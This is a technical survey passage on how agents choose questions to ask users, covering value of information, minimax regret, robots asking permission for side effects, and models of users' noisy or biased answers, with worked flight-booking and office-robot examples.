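If answering a question lowers the user's utility by c, the obvious rule is to stop asking as soon as no question has an EVOI greater than c. Dong and colleagues' language-model agent follows this rule, as did many earlier medical expert systems. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013, first presented in 1991) that the rule is inconsistent, because the agent values each question as if it will act straight after the answer, but can then ask another.

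The rule stops too early when questions are useful only in combination. This can happen even when the facts are less neatly matched than the two terminals. Suppose the agent booking a flight can't ask directly about refunds, but can ask whether the traveller's project is behind schedule and whether she has cancelled a trip before. Each question would get a yes from 80 per cent of travellers who will need a refund and 40 per cent of those who won't. Within each group, the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to the other.

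A yes to either question alone raises the probability that the traveller will need a refund from 0.1 to 0.18. The agent buys the refundable fare only above 0.2, so neither question alone can change its decision, and each has an EVOI of 0. The myopic rule therefore asks neither, whatever the cost. Two yeses raise the probability to 0.31, which changes the decision, and the pair is worth 2.24. Asking both is worthwhile if each costs less than 1.12. A query tree does better, because the agent asks the second question only if the traveller says yes to the first. It then asks 1.44 questions on average, which is worthwhile if each costs less than about 1.56.

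Heckerman and colleagues partly address the case where no single question is worth its cost but several together might be. The agent ranks the questions by value minus cost, then works out what the top two would be worth together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth more than it costs, the agent asks the top-ranked question and starts again. With n questions, the agent values n groups rather than all 2ⁿ.

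Calculating the exact value of a large group of questions is itself hard, so the agent approximates it. In a choice between two decisions, each answer adds weight to the case for one of them. If the answers are related only through the fact the agent is trying to learn, the total weight of many answers roughly follows a bell curve, and the agent can use that curve to estimate the probability that the answers will change its decision.

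The repair finds both the pair of terminal questions and the pair about the traveller's plans when nothing else is on the list, but it can miss them when the list also includes useless questions. Suppose there are three useless questions alongside the two terminal questions, each question costs 0.1, and the ranking happens to put one of the terminal questions last. The agent then considers both terminal questions together only in the group of all five, which costs 0.5. The pair is worth exactly that much, so the agent stops.

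The myopic rule can also make an agent ask too much. In Cohn's tree problem, the agent valued its best question about moves at 0.0212. When it was also going to receive one randomly chosen fact without asking, the question added only 0.0164, and with two such facts it added 0.0121. An agent that ignores what it will learn anyway overvalues the question and may ask it when it isn't worth asking.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses both considerations to train a language model to question users. The training rewards each question for the information it brings immediately and for the progress that tends to follow. It penalizes questions that bring nothing new, because they waste a turn.

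### When to ask, and what to do while waiting

An agent that acts over time can also put off its question. In Cohn's tree problem, an agent that asks before its first move has to guess which branch it will end up in, but if it moves first, it can ask about the branch it has reached. Cohn therefore had the agent ask only when some possible answer would change its next action. On the grid, this rule raised the value of a question about moves from 0.715 to 0.869. It made no difference for questions about rewards, because that information was useful from the start.

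The rule works only if the user answers at once. If she takes a while, an agent that waits until it needs the answer has waited too long. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, consider a robot whose operator is busy with other work and replies after a delay. What the robot should ask depends on where it will be when the reply arrives, and what it should do in the meantime depends on what it has asked. It therefore has to choose the question q and its interim behaviour π together, to maximise:

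R(π) − c(q) + Σ T(s) · Σ Pr(q = j) · V(ψ | q = j, s), summed over states s and answers j

Here R(π) is the reward the robot expects to collect while it waits. T(s) is the probability that it will be in state s when the reply comes, discounted for the delay. The last term is the value of acting optimally from that state, given the reply. For each question, the algorithm finds the best interim behaviour by solving an ordinary planning problem in which the robot receives that value as a final reward. It then picks the best pair of question and interim behaviour. The method is still myopic because it assumes that the robot will ask nothing more.

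The test agent assembles a machine from three components, each of which comes in three types. The agent doesn't know which types the user prefers, can't change a component's type after choosing it, and loses 0.2 for every step until the machine is finished. It may ask one free question at the start, and the answer takes two steps to arrive.

The agent did best when it chose its question and its behaviour together. It asked about a component it was unsure of and, while it waited, settled the ones it was surer about. An agent that kept to its original plan and chose the best question for that plan did less well. It sometimes had to skip the most useful question because the plan would have settled that component before the answer came. An agent that asked the best question and then did nothing until it heard back did worst. It did worse even than an agent that never asked, because losing two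 steps hurt its performance more than the answer helped.

The full method has to plan for every belief the agent might hold after an answer. Even in this small task, that meant 382 beliefs for each state the agent could reach. Cohn and colleagues reduced the work by grouping similar beliefs and planning once per group. If the average rewards under two beliefs never differ by more than ε, the values of the best plans differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With 20 groups, the agent did almost as well as with the full method and took about 30 per cent as long.

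The operator in this model deals with one robot. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. While its question is pending, an agent can continue work that does not depend on the answer, or search existing records for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. A central controller decides which agents submit questions and which of the pending questions the person answers next.

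## How can the agent choose without probabilities, or when a mistake must be avoided?

EVOI and information gain both average over the users the agent might be serving, so their reliability depends on how accurate the agent's probabilities are. Chajewska and colleagues estimated these probabilities from other people's recorded preferences. A new service may have no such records, and Viappiani and Boutilier point out that they are often expensive to collect.

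Even when an agent has good probabilities, the action with the best average result may not be good enough. An agent that always buys the cheap fare may do well on average but badly for the one traveller in ten who needs a refund. A robot that usually saves time by moving boxes will eventually break something its owner can't replace.

An agent can keep a set W of preferences the user might have, without assigning them probabilities, and look for a decision that can't turn out too badly under any of them.

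### Regret

Suppose an airline sells three fares, at different prices from the earlier example. The changeable fare costs 15 more than the cheap one, and the refundable fare costs 40 more. The traveller will keep her plans, change the date or cancel, and the agent has no idea how likely each is. The table gives the value of each fare to each type of traveller. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much less the fare is worth to that traveller than the best fare for her.

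| Fare | Keeps her plans | Changes the date | Cancels | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0 (0) | −60 (45) | −100 (60) | 60 |
| Changeable | −15 (15) | −15 (0) | −70 (30) | 30 |
| Refundable | −40 (40) | −40 (25) | −40 (0) | 40 |

In symbols, the regret of decision u for a user with preferences ω is:

R(u, ω) = max over u′ of v(u′, ω) − v(u, ω)

A decision's max regret is its largest regret for any user in W:

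MR(u, W) = max over ω in W of R(u, ω)

The minimax regret of W, written MMR(W), is the smallest max regret of any decision. Here the changeable fare has the smallest, 30, so the agent buys it. Whatever the traveller's preferences turn out to be, no other fare would have been more than 30 better for her.

This is like a game in which the agent picks a fare and an imaginary adversary then picks the type of traveller for whom that choice looks worst. If the agent picks the changeable fare, the adversary picks the traveller who cancels and names the refundable fare as the better choice.

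A simpler cautious rule, maximin, picks the decision whose worst value is highest. It would choose the refundable fare, because its worst value of −40 is better than −70 or −100. But a traveller who keeps her plans would lose 40 for protection she didn't need. Minimax regret counts that loss because it compares each decision with the best one for the same user.

### Scoring a question by its worst answer

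When the user answers truthfully, the agent removes from W every type of user who would have answered differently. It needs no Bayes' rule. Let W_j be the set that remains after answer j. Since the agent can't say how likely each answer is, it scores a query by the worst one:

WR(q) = max over j of MMR(W_j)

The agent asks the query with the lowest score. There are three useful yes/no questions about the fares:

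| Question | Regret left after "yes" | Regret left after "no" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will you cancel? | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Will you keep your plans? | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Will you change the date? | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The agent should ask whether she will cancel. If she says no, it buys the changeable fare, which is then at most 15 worse than the best fare.

No answer can raise minimax regret, because each answer shrinks W and leaves the adversary fewer users to choose from. A Bayesian agent's expected loss can rise after a particular answer, though it does not rise on average.

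Scoring every allowed query this way takes a minimax calculation for each answer. With the current-solution strategy, the agent avoids most of that work by asking the user to compare two decisions it has already found, its own choice and the adversary's reply. In the fare example, it asks the user to choose between the changeable and refundable fares. Only a traveller who will cancel prefers the refundable fare, so this question works as well as the best one in the table.

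Comparing the option that has the lowest max regret with the adversary's reply can leave more regret than another comparison would. In an example from Viappiani and Boutilier, five products have two features each, and the system doesn't know how much weight the user gives to each feature. Product 5 is a compromise that is never anyone's favourite, but it has the lowest max regret, 0.5. The adversary picks product 4 in reply. Comparing products 5 and 4 leaves a regret of up to 0.1, while comparing products 1 and 4 leaves at most 0.07.

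Viappiani and Boutilier also measure a menu's quality as a recommendation. Its setwise max regret is the most that a user could lose by having to take something from the menu S:

SMR(S) = max over ω in W of [ max over u of v(u, ω) − max over u in S of v(u, ω) ]

The adversary still chooses the user, but she now picks her favourite from S after the adversary has moved. The two measures can differ a lot:

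| Products offered | Largest loss if she takes her pick | Largest regret left if the pick is only an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (current solution) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

As with expected utility, the best menu to recommend is also a best question of its size, and its score as a recommendation equals its score as a question. The Bayesian proof also works here, except that query iteration now replaces each option with the decision that has the lowest max regret after the user picks that option.

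Viappiani and Boutilier extend the current-solution strategy to avoid searching through every longer menu. They repeatedly add the decision the adversary would choose against the menu so far. In the example, this gives products 5, 4 and 3, with a setwise regret of 0.11. Query iteration then lowers the regret to 0.07, compared with 0.047 for the best menu of three. For a menu of two, the current-solution strategy followed by query iteration is never worse than the strategy alone.

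### Learning what a policy should aim for

The method is more useful when the decision is a policy, because a designer would otherwise have to specify an exact reward for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. Their system asks bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s and b is halfway between its current bounds, so either answer halves the interval.

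Choosing a query therefore means choosing a state and an action. One simple rule picks the pair with the widest reward interval. The current-solution rule multiplies each interval's width by how often the agent's policy, or the adversary's, would take that action in that state, and picks the pair with the largest product. It uses this weighting because a reward that neither policy ever collects can't affect the regret between them.

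To find the policy with the lowest max regret, the program first solves the problem against a short list of adversary moves, each a reward function paired with its best policy. It then finds the move that gives the resulting policy the most regret, adds it to the list and solves again. It stops when no move gives more regret than those already on the list. Finding the adversary's best move is slow, so Regan and Boutilier also tested an approximation, whose average error in minimax regret was well under 10 per cent.

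In tests on 20 random planning problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions and so 50 unknown rewards, the system using the current-solution rule reached zero max regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. It usually had a nearly optimal policy before the fiftieth question and needed the remaining questions to prove it. At the end, the reward intervals still had 68 per cent of their original total width. The widest-interval rule cut the total to 16 per cent but reduced regret more slowly.

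A second test was about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and by then the system had asked about only 12 per cent of the rewards. When it chose policies and questions by maximin, it asked about 68 per cent and ended up with worse policies.

Computing minimax regret exactly is NP-hard for policies, so it can be too slow when a user is waiting for the next question. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, use the fact that the adversary only needs policies that are best for some possible reward function. They compute a small sample of these policies in advance and add the error that sampling could cause to the regret they report, so the guarantee still holds. While the user thinks, the program replaces policies that earlier answers have ruled out with new ones.

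The test case was a system that prompts a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. A caregiver must say how bad delays and intrusive prompts are, which gives 12 unknown rewards. The simulated system allowed one second to compute regret and ten seconds for each answer. It cut the guaranteed regret to 20 per cent of its initial level after about 12 questions and found the optimal policy after about 60. With a sample that never changed, it needed almost 35 questions to reach 20 per cent and then stopped improving at about 18 per cent. The answers in all these tests were simulated and always correct.

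### Side effects the user hasn't permitted

A choice with low regret can still cause some harm, and a user may want a robot never to do certain things without permission, however much time they would save. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, makes this a fixed rule. It describes the world by features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open, and sorts them into three groups: free features, which the robot knows it may change; locked features, which it knows it must not change; and unknown features, which it must treat as locked until the user says otherwise.

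In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office. It could walk across a carpet and make it dirty, or go through door 2, with or without moving a box out of the way. Suppose the possible routes are these:

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 8 |
| Past box 1 | box 1, door 2 | 10 |
| Past box 2 | box 2, door 2 | 11 |
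| Around the boxes | door 2 | 14 |
| The long way round | none | 20 |

Without asking, the robot must go the long way. It may ask one question, about whether it can change each of k features.

The robot first works out which features could matter. It plans as if it were free to change every unknown feature, and finds the carpet route. Then it locks the carpet and plans again, which adds box 1 and door 2 to the list. It keeps locking combinations of the features it has found until it finds no new ones. The office also has a third box and a third door, but no best route changes them, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

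Four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the robot only has to plan for five of them. For example, if the best route with the carpet locked doesn't touch box 2, it is still the best route when box 2 is also locked. But in the worst case, the number of plans doubles with each additional relevant feature.

The robot then chooses the k features to ask about. Regret here means how much better the robot could have done by asking about a different set of k features. To find the worst case for a query q, the adversary picks a route π′ that changes at most k unknown features, and supposes that the user allows exactly those changes. With V for the value of a route:

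MR(q) = max over π′ of [ V(π′) − the best V(π) among routes that change only features in both q and π′ ]

In this example, k = 2 and each step counts as −1. If the robot asks about the carpet and door 2, the worst case is that the user would have let it open door 2 and move box 1, but not cross the carpet. The robot then has permission only for the door, so it takes 14 steps instead of 10, a regret of 4. If it asks about the carpet and either box, the worst-case regret is 10, because moving a box doesn't help unless the robot can also open the door. Any pair without the carpet has a worst-case regret of 12. The robot should therefore ask about the carpet and door 2.

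The robot can often find this query without checking every pair. It starts with one query, finds the adversary's route, and adds the features on that route to a pool. It then considers only queries made from features in the pool, and stops when their adversary routes add no new features. If the pool starts with the carpet and door 2, it gains box 1 and then stops growing, so the robot never has to consider box 2. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best query from such a pool is the best overall. The robot can also use a test to skip some of the pool's queries that can't beat one it has already checked.

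The experiment used 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, each of which the user might or might not mind the robot dirtying. The robot preferred walking on carpets but always had one safe path without them. Both the method and exhaustive search found a minimax-regret query every time, but exhaustive search's running time grew much faster with k.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted Viappiani and Boutilier's chain of adversaries, which adds all the unknown features on the most damaging route at each step. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a short version of the work, reports that this method is faster still. It did well when k was small, but it can use up all k features on one attractive route. The gap between methods was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. With few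 relevant features, or a k close to ten, nearly any sensible method found a good query.

A badly chosen question can't make this robot unsafe, because the rule about permission applies to the route the robot finally takes. A designer can therefore use rough approximations to choose the question, and the only risk is a less useful answer.

### When the robot knows no safe plan

All of this assumed that the robot already had a safe route it could improve. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption. Its robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or proves that none exists.

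In this version of the office, only the carpet route and the two routes past the boxes exist. To prove that the task is impossible, the robot needs a locked feature on every route, such as the carpet and door 2. To find a safe route, it has to rule out every way in which the user could block all three. There are two smallest blocking sets:

- the carpet and door 2
- the carpet, box 1 and box 2

If each blocking set contains a feature the robot knows is free, at least one route must be open. The carpet is in both sets, so permission to cross it guarantees an open route.

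The robot doesn't know in advance which of the two outcomes it is heading for, so it scores each feature by its expected contribution to both:

score = Pr(free) × share of remaining blocking sets that contain it + Pr(locked) × share of remaining routes that contain it

If every feature is equally likely to be free or locked, the carpet scores 0.67, door 2 scores 0.58 and each box scores 0.42, so the robot asks about the carpet first.

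This method uses probabilities only to choose questions. If the probabilities are wrong, the robot may ask more questions than necessary, but it still won't change anything without permission.

The paper's formula for finding the blocking sets is flawed because it requires each set to share exactly one feature with every route. Suppose there are three routes, which change features A and B, B and C, and C and A. Locking any two features blocks all three routes, but no set meets the formula's condition. The list of blocking sets would therefore be empty, and the robot would conclude that a safe route exists before it had asked anything. The formula should instead find the smallest sets that share at least one feature with every route. The robot can also check its conclusion by trying to plan a route using only permitted changes, as it did in the largest experiment.

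In tests with 10 to 14 carpets, this score led to nearly as few questions as the best possible plan. A second score, which estimates how many questions would remain after each answer, came slightly closer to the best plan but took a little more computation. With 14 carpets, computing the best plan took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than computing either score. Asking first about the route most likely to be safe can waste questions. In one example, two routes share a feature that is slightly less likely to be free than the others. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when starting with the likeliest route. The average is lower because a "no" about the shared feature rules out both routes, so no more questions are needed.

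### Questions about unlikely users

The main objection to minimax regret is that it gives a one-in-a-thousand user as much weight as a typical one. Suppose that 599 travellers in 1,000 keep their plans, 400 change the date and one cancels. An agent using minimax regret still asks whether the traveller will cancel. With these probabilities, that question has an EVOI of 0.03, while asking whether she will keep her plans has an EVOI of about 9.

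Choosing without probabilities still requires assumptions, because someone has to decide which preferences belong in W. Adding one extreme type can change both the question and the decision. If W leaves out the actual user's preferences, the guarantee doesn't cover her.

Scoring questions by their worst answer can also leave the agent with no reason to ask anything, if every available question has an answer that doesn't reduce the regret. In the fare example, "Will you change the date?" counts as no improvement because a "no" leaves the regret at 30, even though a "yes" would settle the choice.

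Wang and Boutilier found in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* that this happens quickly. Their simulated agent bid for three goods in separate auctions without knowing what each combination was worth to its user on a scale from 0 to 1. It chose questions by their worst answer and stopped after at most five questions in every run. At that point, it could guarantee only that its regret was below 0.8 on average.

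They had better results when the agent assumed some probabilities and used them only to choose questions. It asked the question with the largest expected reduction in minimax regret:

MMR(W) − Σ Pr(q = j) · MMR(W_j), summed over the answers j

After 20 questions, the guaranteed limit on regret averaged below 0.1, and the agent's actual regret was close to zero. The method also worked with inaccurate probabilities. In a flight-booking test, most users had similar preferences, but an agent that assumed all preferences were equally likely still reduced regret very quickly. An agent with a roughly correct prior did better, finding the best flight within four questions every time.

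In the fare example, an agent following this rule asks whether the traveller will keep her plans, which is also the question with the highest EVOI. But if she says no, the agent buys the refundable fare, because it still makes the final decision by minimax regret. Of every 401 travellers who give that answer, 400 only want to change the date, and each of them loses 25 so that the other one doesn't lose 30. This is too cautious for air fares, but the same caution is reasonable when the rare case is a broken heirloom or an escaped cat, and the approach seems most worthwhile there.

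The agent also usually can't guarantee in advance how many questions it will need. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* addresses this with two methods, used in turn. The first quickly shrinks the set of possible weights but gives a guarantee only after the user has answered. The second has a proven limit on the expected number of questions. Participants answered about 40 questions on average. For products with many attributes, *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) lets users skip questions or stop early.

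Most of these guarantees also require the user to answer correctly. A Bayesian agent can treat an answer as weak evidence, but an agent that removes users from W after each answer may remove the real user after one wrong answer.

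## What if the user answers badly, or the agent's model of the user is wrong?

If an agent's response model allows for mistakes, the agent can work out in advance how much they will lower a question's value.

In the flight example, suppose travellers give the wrong answer to the refund question with probability ε, whether or not they will need a refund. One traveller in ten needs one, and a correct "yes" saves her 80. The other nine don't, and a mistaken "yes" makes them pay 20 for nothing. If the agent follows the answer, the question is worth:

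0.1 × 80 × (1 − ε) − 0.9 × 20 × ε = 8 − 26ε

With an error rate of 10 per cent, the question's value is 5.4 instead of 8. The value falls to zero at an error rate of about 31 per cent, because a "yes" is then too weak as evidence to justify changing the fare. Higher error rates don't make it negative, since an agent that knows the rate will ignore the answer.

### Two models of mistakes

In the constant-noise model, the user picks each option other than her favourite with the same small probability β, so she picks her favourite from a menu of k options with probability 1 − (k − 1)β. The model is easy to compute with, but it gives a home she hates the same probability of being chosen as a close second choice.

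In the logistic model, often called the Boltzmann model, worse mistakes are rarer:

Pr(she picks u | ω) = e^(γ · v(u, ω)) / Σ e^(γ · v(u′, ω)), summed over every option u′ on the menu

The number γ measures how reliable she is. She picks the worse of two options about 27 per cent of the time if their values differ by 1/γ, and less than 1 per cent of the time if they differ by 5/γ.

### Is the best recommendation still the best question?

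When users answer truthfully, the best menu to recommend is also a best question of its size. Viappiani and Boutilier examined this result under both kinds of noise. With noise, the expected utility of selection (EUS) averages over what users would actually pick, including their mistakes.

Under constant noise the result holds for menus of at most k options instead of exactly k, because a longer menu gives the user more ways to choose wrongly. If β is 0.1, she picks her favourite of two options 90 per cent of the time but her favourite of three only 80 per cent of the time, so adding an option that nobody wants lowers EUS. This also weakens the guarantee for building a menu greedily. A randomised version of the greedy method is guaranteed only 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the best EUS on average.

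Under logistic noise the result holds only approximately. With two options that differ by z, the user's expected loss from picking the wrong one is:

z / (1 + e^(γz))

The loss is small when z is small, because little is at stake, and when z is large, because she rarely errs. It peaks at about 0.279/γ, when z is about 1.279/γ and she errs 22 per cent of the time. The largest possible loss is about 0.46/γ for three options and about 1.1/γ for ten. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the menu with the highest EUS falls short of the best question by no more than the largest possible loss for that number of options.

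They consider the loss small. Two options whose values differ by 0.279/γ are so similar that the user would confuse them 43 per cent of the time. But what matters to the agent is how the loss compares with the value of asking, and their own figures show that it can be much larger. They return to the five products from the regret example, now with every weighting of the two features equally likely:

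| Response model | Best pair to recommend | Its EVOI | Best pair to ask about | Its EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1 and 4 | 0.124 | 1 and 4 | 0.124 |
| Constant noise, β = 0.1 | 1 and 4 | 0.091 | 1 and 4 | 0.091 |
| Logistic, γ = 10 | 1 and 4 | 0.112 | 1 and 4 | 0.112 |
| Logistic, γ = 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.005 | 3 and 4 | 0.020 |

In the last row, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.279, fourteen times the value of the best question. The best recommendation has only a quarter of that question's EVOI. A very unreliable user has the best chance of telling products 3 and 4 apart, because each is strong on the feature where the other is worthless. An agent can therefore rely on the equivalence when mistakes are mild, but should calculate EVOI directly when they are frequent.

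### Near-equal options

Viappiani and Boutilier also give three examples of a choice between two items, with γ = 3:

| Values of the two items | Chance of picking the worse one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 5% | 0.047 |
| 0.66 and 0.33 | 27% | 0.089 |
| 1 and 0.99 | 49% | 0.005 |

The user chooses nearly at random between the last two items, but she loses almost nothing by choosing wrong. Mistakes in the middle row do the most harm, because the difference there is big enough to matter but still easy to miss.

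This is reassuring if she will keep what she picks. If her pick only serves to answer the agent's question, choosing between options she likes almost equally wastes her time. It may also mislead an agent that assumes constant noise, because the agent would treat her answer as 90 per cent reliable.

Some methods favour questions that the user will find hard to answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) criticise a popular rule called volume removal, which tries to eliminate as many possible preferences as it can. A robot using this rule to learn how fast to move might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The researchers prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal. Information gain, which discounts random answers, gives that question a score of zero.

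### Do people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people on two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing objects into baskets) and 12 people on a real robot arm. For each task, a participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each rule, and rated how easy each one was. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In both simulations, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart when answering these questions, and they preferred the behaviour the system learned from them.

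The study is good evidence against volume removal, but it didn't compare information gain with EVOI. Only results from simulated users support the paper's two other remedies. One lets the user answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers. The other subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and stops asking when no question's gain exceeds its penalty.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, tested EVOI with a logistic response model. Their simulated car could ask its passenger to choose between two manoeuvres, such as slowing down and changing lanes to overtake, and did so when the best question's EVOI passed a threshold. The 22 participants also tried a car that asked when it was unsure how good its best action was, and one that asked at random moments:

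| Average result | EVOI | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| "Choices between reasonable options" (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.82 | 3.41 |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated from the step before | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Departure from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |

EVOI was significantly better than the uncertainty rule on only one of the five ratings, the timing of the questions. Most of the uncertainty rule's questions were repeats, so a simple ban on repetition might have narrowed the gap. The printed formula for EVOI picks the best action separately for each possible user before averaging, which would give every question a value of zero. The program did ask questions, so it presumably averaged first. Myers and colleagues add that people may struggle to compare two movements of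 a robot arm without seeing them. They suggest showing both in a simulator, which they had not yet tried.

Newer work measures effort more directly. In *CRED* (2026), every participant answered six questions per task under each of three methods. They found the proposed method's questions easier and less mentally demanding. *Beyond Labels* (2026) measures the effort a question takes by how many seconds people need to answer it. It used data from 83 people who picked the most positive word from a set and 63 who ranked the whole set. Both groups took longer with larger sets, but each extra word added much more time for those who ranked. An agent that counts only questions would miss this difference.

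People decide more slowly when their preference is weaker, so *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the time a person takes to answer as a signal of preference strength, alongside the choice itself. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) instead estimates how reliable an answer will be before asking, and favours options that are similar enough to be informative but different enough to compare with confidence.

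### When the agent has ruled out the truth

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how often users make mistakes and gives nonzero probability to every kind of user it might meet. If either assumption is false, the EVOI it calculates can be badly wrong, because the calculation uses only the agent's beliefs.

Suppose the agent booking the flight is certain that the traveller won't need a refund. It will then calculate that asking her about refunds is worth nothing, so it won't ask. If she says unprompted that she will need a refund, an agent that allows for mistakes will treat this as one, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

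Near-certainty can have the same effect. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.001 to the traveller needing a refund, and 10 per cent of answers are wrong. One "yes" raises the probability to only 0.009, far below the 0.2 at which the agent would change fares, so a myopic agent sees no value in asking. Changing the booking would take three independent pieces of evidence this strong. If one traveller in ten actually needs a refund, the question would be worth 5.4 to an agent that knew this.

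An agent can become overconfident when it learns from poor teaching. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that watches a user demonstrate how to carry a cup of coffee. She keeps the cup away from her laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot may conclude that she doesn't mind the cup being near people, and then has to use its first questions to correct that conclusion.

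Their remedy sorts the features of the task into three groups. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well, discards what it learned about those she neglected, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. This leaves it uncertain mainly about the neglected features, so when it chooses questions by information gain, it asks about those. In simulation, this improved the robot's results by 13 per cent after five questions and 11 per cent after ten, compared with starting from the uncorrected belief.

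Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about. Twelve participants tried every combination of the two remedies. The corrected belief and the explanation each improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and they worked better together. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload. However, the robot in this study was given a correct list of the neglected features. In simulations where it had to work out the list itself, it sometimes discarded good information and started from a worse position.

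The explanations also had a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the robot couldn't learn how to weigh that feature against the others from answers about it alone. One participant preferred to balance the features herself. Merker and colleagues propose drawing the user's attention to more features as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

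### An answer that leaves the user worse off

A wrong response model can do more damage than a wrong belief that stops the agent from asking. Suppose the agent correctly believes that one traveller in ten will need a refund, and assumes that everyone answers truthfully. In fact, half of those who won't need one say "yes" to be safe. Leaving the seat aside, the results are:

| Traveller | Share | Value if the agent doesn't ask | Value if it asks and believes her |
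|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a refund, says yes | 0.10 | −100 | −20 |
| Doesn't need one, says yes | 0.45 | 0 | −20 |
| Doesn't need one, says no | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −10 | −11 |

The agent calculates that the question is worth 8, but asking it lowers the average by 1, even if answering takes no effort.

This doesn't contradict the proof that EVOI is never negative, because the proof averages over the answers the agent expects. Here the agent expects a "yes" from 10 per cent of travellers but gets one from 55 per cent. After a "yes", the agent is certain that the traveller needs a refund, but the true probability is 0.10/0.55, or about 18 per cent. An agent with the right response model would keep the cheap fare whatever she said, because 18 per cent is below the 20 per cent threshold, and so would value the question at zero.

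After a few dozen bookings, the agent could notice that far too many people were saying "yes", but it can't check for this with a single user.

### How much accuracy does the model need?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that specially constructed small biases in a person's behaviour can make the agent's estimate of her preferences arbitrarily wrong. It also proves that, under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the estimate grows at most in proportion to the error in the agent's model of how she responds. If those assumptions hold, improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect.

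The kind of error also matters. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared them will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme cases of this error, the robot takes a person's choice as strong evidence for the opposite of what they want.

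The logistic model is a common default, but it can fail badly for people whose mistakes follow a pattern. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes logistic noise infers that the two rewards are about equally good. In simulations, using the wrong model impaired the robot's learning much more than the irrationality did. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that to fit the logistic model perfectly, a person would have to know exactly what each option is worth to her, and someone new to a task doesn't know this.

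Better questions can't make up for a model of the user that is too simple. In the simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a system that described preferences as a weighted sum of features chose its questions actively, but it stopped improving while it still got more than 10 per cent of preferences wrong. A more flexible model kept improving with the same kind of questions.

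Selecting questions carefully can even make matters worse when the agent's model is wrong. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that, under a misspecified model, information gain favours experiments that look highly informative according to the model but turn out not to be. It proposes imagining an adversary who can distort the model up to a limit, which someone still has to set, and choosing the experiment that does best against the worst distortion. This resembles minimax regret, except that the adversary alters the model as a whole instead of picking the user.

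### Fitting the person to the model

A designer can try to make people answer the way the response model assumes, instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's comparisons. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a game. One clip might earn more points while the other showed better decisions, and two common response models make different predictions about which clip people prefer.

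| What the experimenters changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's points, or how far its decisions fell short of the best | Answers fitted the intended model better in both cases |
| Trained people to judge by one standard | Answers fitted better in both cases |
| Trained people in one game, then questioned them about another | Only the training to judge by points carried over |
| Reworded the question | Helped for some models in some settings |

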